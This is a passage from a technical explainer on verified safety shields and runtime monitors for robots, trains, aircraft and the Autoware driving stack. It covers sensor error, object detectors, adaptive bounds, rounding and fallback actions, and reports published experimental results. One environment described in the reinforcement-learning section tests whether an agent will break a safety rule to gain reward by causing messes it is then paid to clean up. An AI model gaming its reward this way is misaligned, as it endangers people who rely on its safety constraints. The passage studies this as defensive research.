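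Neither method scales well to many variables. The factory with six opponents has 14 position coordinates, and dividing each into only ten intervals would give 10¹⁴ cells. The four-point shield for the ball took about 115 million simulations, which ran in 19 minutes. At that speed, one simulation per cell would take about 30 years. The Münster group avoided the problem by proving the robot's contract separately for each opponent. An engineer could divide a sampled shield in the same way, provided that some action, such as stopping, is safe with respect to all the opponents at once.

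A shield can also save computation by analysing only what can happen next. The Snake shield calculated risks while the snake was moving towards the next crossing. It could calculate them 17 steps ahead in under a second, although the time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

The two methods could also be combined. A sampled shield shows the rough shape of the safe region within minutes, which can help an engineer guess an invariant and then prove it in dL. Brorholt and colleagues list formal verification of their sampled strategies as future work. Until a sampled shield is verified, it is better suited to systems that can tolerate a rare failure than to cars. One such system is an oil pump that occasionally overfills a tank with an overflow basin.

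## When the running system differs from the verified model

Sampled shields and dL proofs both describe a model, and the real machine may behave differently. Its sensors may measure the state inaccurately, the exact slope of a track or grip of a tyre may be unknown, and its software rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact. Researchers have addressed some of these gaps by replacing an unrealistic assumption with a weaker one, which must still be true of the machine.

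### Sensors with bounded errors

A model monitor compares the old state, the action and the new state, but it has only sensor readings. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, assume that every reading lies within a known distance Δ of the true value. Before the system runs, the engineer proves that the controller's choices are safe for *every* possible true value within Δ of a reading. While it runs, the monitor checks whether the model allows a transition from *some* possible true value within Δ of one reading to some possible true value within Δ of the next.

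In one example, an aircraft avoids another that flies at a constant speed of 0.5, measured with an error of up to 0.1. Two correct readings can differ by up to 0.2, so a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings must accept any change up to that size. A faulty sensor can then drift a little at every sample without causing an alarm. Over ten comparisons, the accepted drift can reach 2.2, more than four times the measured aircraft's true speed.

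Mitsch and Platzer's remedy is to carry forward the range of true values that all the readings so far allow. With three invented readings, this works as follows:

| Reading | True speeds this reading allows | True speeds all readings allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | none |

Neighbouring readings differ by at most 0.2, so the simpler monitor accepts all three. The monitor with memory raises the alarm at the third.

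Sensor error makes monitors less reliable even when the assumption holds. In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error, about 6 per cent of the steps that the water tank's monitor accepted did not fit the model, and it raised false alarms on about 7 per cent of the steps that did fit. The aircraft's monitor missed no deviations, but it raised false alarms on 19 per cent of the valid steps. A missed deviation isn't necessarily dangerous, because the controller allows for every true value near the reading.

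A sensor that freezes or fails outright violates the assumption. Mitsch and Platzer leave such faults to sensor fusion, which combines several sensors and can discard an implausible reading.

### Agents that learn from images

Fulton and Platzer's method ruled out agents that rely on a camera. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, place an object detector between the camera and the monitor. Each step runs as follows:

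1. The agent receives the full image and proposes an action.
2. The detector finds the positions of the safety-relevant objects in the same image.
3. A controller monitor, derived from a dL proof, checks the action against these positions.
4. If the check fails, the system replaces the action with a random safe one.

The researchers trained the detector on synthetic pictures made by pasting one image of each relevant object onto a background. The detector can ignore objects that affect only the reward, because the agent learns about those from the full image.

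The guarantee requires every detected position to be within a distance ε of the true one. In the simplest example, a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the monitor uses the stop-line inequality with a shortened gap:

```
v² + (a + b)(a·T_S² + 2·v·T_S)  <  2b(gap − ε)
```

At 10 m/s and a sample time of 0.5 s, the car in the earlier example needed a gap of 17.35 m to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the detector can misplace the car and the obstacle by up to half a metre each, ε has to be 1 m and the measured gap has to exceed 18.35 m. The theorem also assumes that the model of the motion is correct and that a safe action always exists.

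Hunt and colleagues tested the method in four simple simulated environments, with and without the monitor. These are the medians of at least four training runs:

| Environment | Reward without monitor | Reward with monitor | Unsafe actions without | Unsafe actions with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Finding a goal | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
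| Clearing up messes | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The monitor prevented every unsafe action with almost no loss of reward, and in the cruise control the reward was much higher. The last environment tests whether an agent will break the safety rule to earn more reward. Hitting an obstacle creates new messes, which the agent earns reward for clearing up.

Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. The assumptions are reasonable for computer-drawn scenes in which each kind of object always has the same size, but they are much harder to meet on a street. Their detector reports an object only if it calculates at least a 50 per cent probability that the object is present. If a pedestrian in dark clothing gets 40 per cent, the monitor receives no position for the pedestrian, and the agent may drive on. This can happen even if the detector's average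 error on test images is low. The system also has no model monitor to detect observed motion that doesn't fit the model.

### A train on an unknown slope

Some unknown quantities can be estimated more precisely as the system runs. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent design shields that start with cautious bounds and tighten them with measurements. Their main example is a train that must stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope.

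In one version, the train can accelerate or brake at 4 m/s². Gravity adds an unknown acceleration f(x), which depends on the position x and is positive downhill. The designer knows only that f never exceeds F = 3 m/s² and that it changes by at most k = 0.0025 m/s² per metre of track. A shield that uses only F must allow for a worst-case net deceleration of 4 − 3 = 1 m/s², at which the train needs 450 m to stop from 30 m/s.

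The safety proof also contains a parameter y, which stands for any correct upper bound on f at the train's current position. The train will stop within 450 m at worst, and over that distance f can rise by at most 0.0025 × 450 = 1.125 m/s². The braking distance is therefore at most

```
v² / ( 2·(B − min(F, y + k·v²/(2·(B − F)))) )
```

where B is the braking rate on level track. If y is 0.5, the brakes slow the train at 4 − 1.625 = 2.375 m/s² or more, and it stops within 190 m. Between decisions, the model increases y at the rate k·v, so y remains a correct bound as the train moves along the track.

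The shield calculates y from noisy measurements of f. If it gives n readings equal weight, the bound is

```
average of (reading + k·distance)  +  z·σ/√n
```

Here "distance" is how far the train has moved since each reading, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z depends on the accepted probability of error. For one in a million, z is 4.75. Suppose that σ is 0.2 m/s², the train has been travelling at 30 m/s and taking one reading a second, and the readings average 0.1 m/s²:

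| Readings used | Allowance for distance | Allowance for noise | Bound on f (m/s²) | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3 | 450 m |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 247 m |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 206 m |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 228 m |

Averaging more readings reduces the noise but includes older ones, taken when the slope may have been different. Here four readings give a tighter bound than one or sixteen.

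The shield must select its readings independently of their values. If it took many readings and kept only the lowest, the bound would be too optimistic and the stated probability of error would be wrong. It also can't reuse a reading for a later decision, because the earlier result may have influenced where the train went next.

### A limit on the total probability of error

Every inference has a small risk of producing a wrong bound. The designer sets a safety budget, which limits the total probability of error, and the shield subtracts the risk of each inference from it. With a budget of one in a thousand, the shield can make 1,000 inferences that each have a one-in-a-million risk. Once the budget is used up, it stops using new measurements. Existing bounds remain valid, although a bound on the local slope loosens as the train moves on. If the environment fits the model, the main theorem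 guarantees that the whole run is safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget.

The engineer must prove that the invariant is preserved, that a safe action always exists, and that each rule for inferring a bound is sound. A tighter bound must also never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The case studies required 32 such proofs. KeYmaera X completed 27 automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user can complete each of the other five in under an hour.

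Feng and colleagues compared an agent without a shield, one with fixed bounds and one with an adaptive shield. The table gives averages over three training runs, and the rewards are comparable only within a row:

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed bounds | Reward, adaptive | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train, slope changes quickly, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
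| Train, slope changes slowly, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

No agent with either shield crashed. In the train and aircraft tasks, the adaptive shield recovered from about half to nearly all of the reward lost to fixed bounds. The robot with fixed bounds never crossed the river because it could never determine with certainty where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the water, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

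In the aircraft task, for example, the agent can manoeuvre less sharply if the other aircraft follows the collision-avoidance rules. Two independent clues can indicate this, and each is wrong once in 10,000 cases. The error budget for each flight is one in ten million, so one clue is not enough. Both clues are wrong together only once in 100 million cases, which is within the budget.

As expected, the train with the noisy sensor crashed more often with larger budgets. It crashed an average of 124 times during training with a budget of 10 per cent per episode, once in three training runs at 0.1 per cent, and never at 0.001 per cent or less.

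The statistical method also affects the reward. The single-hill experiment used Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. Replacing it with the cruder Chebyshev inequality lowered the reward to 5.4, no better than with fixed bounds.

These results support the claim that measurement can make a shield less cautious without making it unsafe. The researchers simulated tracks and sensors that fitted the assumptions, so the results don't test those assumptions. On a real railway, someone would have to justify F, k and the noise distribution. Weak brakes would also violate this model, which treats the commanded braking rate as known.

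### What the Autoware study proved and measured

Autoware's controller is much larger than any of these models, and it is not learned. In the version Ishii studied, it steers by pure pursuit, a geometric rule that aims the car along an arc towards a point on its route. It sets the acceleration with a PID controller, a standard formula based on the speed error. Like a contract, the proof leaves out these details.

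Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove two properties of a car heading for a target point:

- The car stays inside a narrow band around an arc to the target, and if it comes within a distance ε of the target, its speed is within a set range.
- If the car is moving and the target is ahead, some sequence of accelerations takes it to the target at an acceptable speed.

The proofs depend on assumptions about the starting state, the steering and the acceleration. For example, the steering must keep the target inside the band, and the car must have enough distance left to reach the required speed. Ishii used a script to check these assumptions on recorded drives.

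The recordings came from 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku, in Tokyo. Ishii ran them in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which has a physics engine, then divided the recordings into thousands of overlapping stretches, each ending at a target point. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

| Result for a stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state violated the assumptions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
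| All checks passed, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All checks passed, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| A later check failed, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A later check failed, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The car reached its target in every recorded stretch that passed all the checks. The proof doesn't guarantee this, because it shows only that suitable accelerations exist. About 16 per cent of the stretches in the simple simulator and 23 per cent in AWSIM violated at least one assumption, so the proof doesn't apply to them. With a position tolerance of 5 cm, only 64 per cent of the stretches in the simple simulator and 44 per cent in AWSIM passed every check and reached the target.

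The recordings also showed accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s², although the controller was supposed to limit acceleration to 1 m/s² in either direction. Ishii set the model's limit to 1.5 m/s², which covered most of these outliers, and the rest counted as violations. The model assumes at most 0.03 s between control decisions, the longest interval observed, but the software permits up to 0.06 s. On a busier computer, the interval could exceed 0.03 s, and the proof would no longer apply.

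Planning or control failures prevented recordings on 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM. Ishii excluded these routes and could not determine exactly why the AWSIM failures occurred. The percentages therefore cover only drives that went well enough to be recorded. The script also doesn't check each movement against the differential equations, as a model monitor would. The proofs don't cover other road users, so the study can't establish that Autoware avoids collisions.

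### Rounded numbers and numerical solvers

Rounding can affect the monitor itself. In the stop-line example, holding the speed made both sides of the inequality exactly 200. If the true value on the left were slightly above 200 and the computer rounded it down, the monitor would accept an action that the contract forbids. A small safety margin can cover this error, which is tiny compared with sensor error. Mitsch and Platzer point to VeriPhy, a tool that turns monitor formulas into verified machine code.

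Numerical solvers can make larger errors. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s stops after exactly 10 m. A crude solver with steps of 0.1 s might treat the speed as constant during each step. If it uses the speed at the start of the step, the car stops after 10.5 m, and if it uses the speed at the end, after 9.5 m. The first calculation would predict a false collision with an obstacle 10.2 m ahead, and the second would miss a real collision with an obstacle 9.8 m ahead.

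Suppose a crude solver moves a car 1 m in its first step, while the model's equations predict 0.975 m. Simulink's usual solvers are much more accurate, but their smaller errors could still make an exact model monitor reject a correct simulation. An engineer has to build a tolerance for such errors into the model before deriving the monitor, just as for sensor noise.

### Having a safe response after the alarm

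Detecting a broken assumption helps only if some action can still keep the system safe. A fallback can replace a rejected command before it takes effect, but a model monitor's alarm comes one sample late. For that case, Mitsch and Platzer prove only that the fallback would have preserved the invariant if it had started at the last sample before the deviation.

The same distinction would apply to Autoware. Ishii considers the checks fast enough to run during a drive but leaves enforcement to future work. A live monitor could limit an excessive acceleration command before the car carried it out, but if the car had already left the band around its arc, limiting the next command wouldn't undo that.

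The train may have no safe response. Suppose it is travelling at 30 m/s, 210 m from its stopping point, and is relying on the braking distance of 206 m. The track then drops more steeply than the designer thought possible, with f = 3.5 m/s². The brakes now slow the train by only 0.5 m/s², so it needs 900 m to stop. A slope sensor could detect this at once, but no action would prevent the overrun.

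The published shield wouldn't raise an alarm either. It replaces a bound only when a new one is tighter, so a reading of 3.5 would leave the assumed maximum of 3 in place. An engineer could add a check for readings that contradict F, but that would improve only detection.

A safe response depends on what the system can do and how much room it has left. The factory robot can stop without knowing its distance from anything, so stopping is still a useful fallback if its distance sensor fails and a monitor detects the failure in time. The train must already have left enough room to brake. If the designer had assumed F = 3.5 from the start, the braking distance would have been 900 m instead of 450 m before any measurements, and 424 m instead of 206 m with the four readings. The train would then have had to brake much earlier on every approach.
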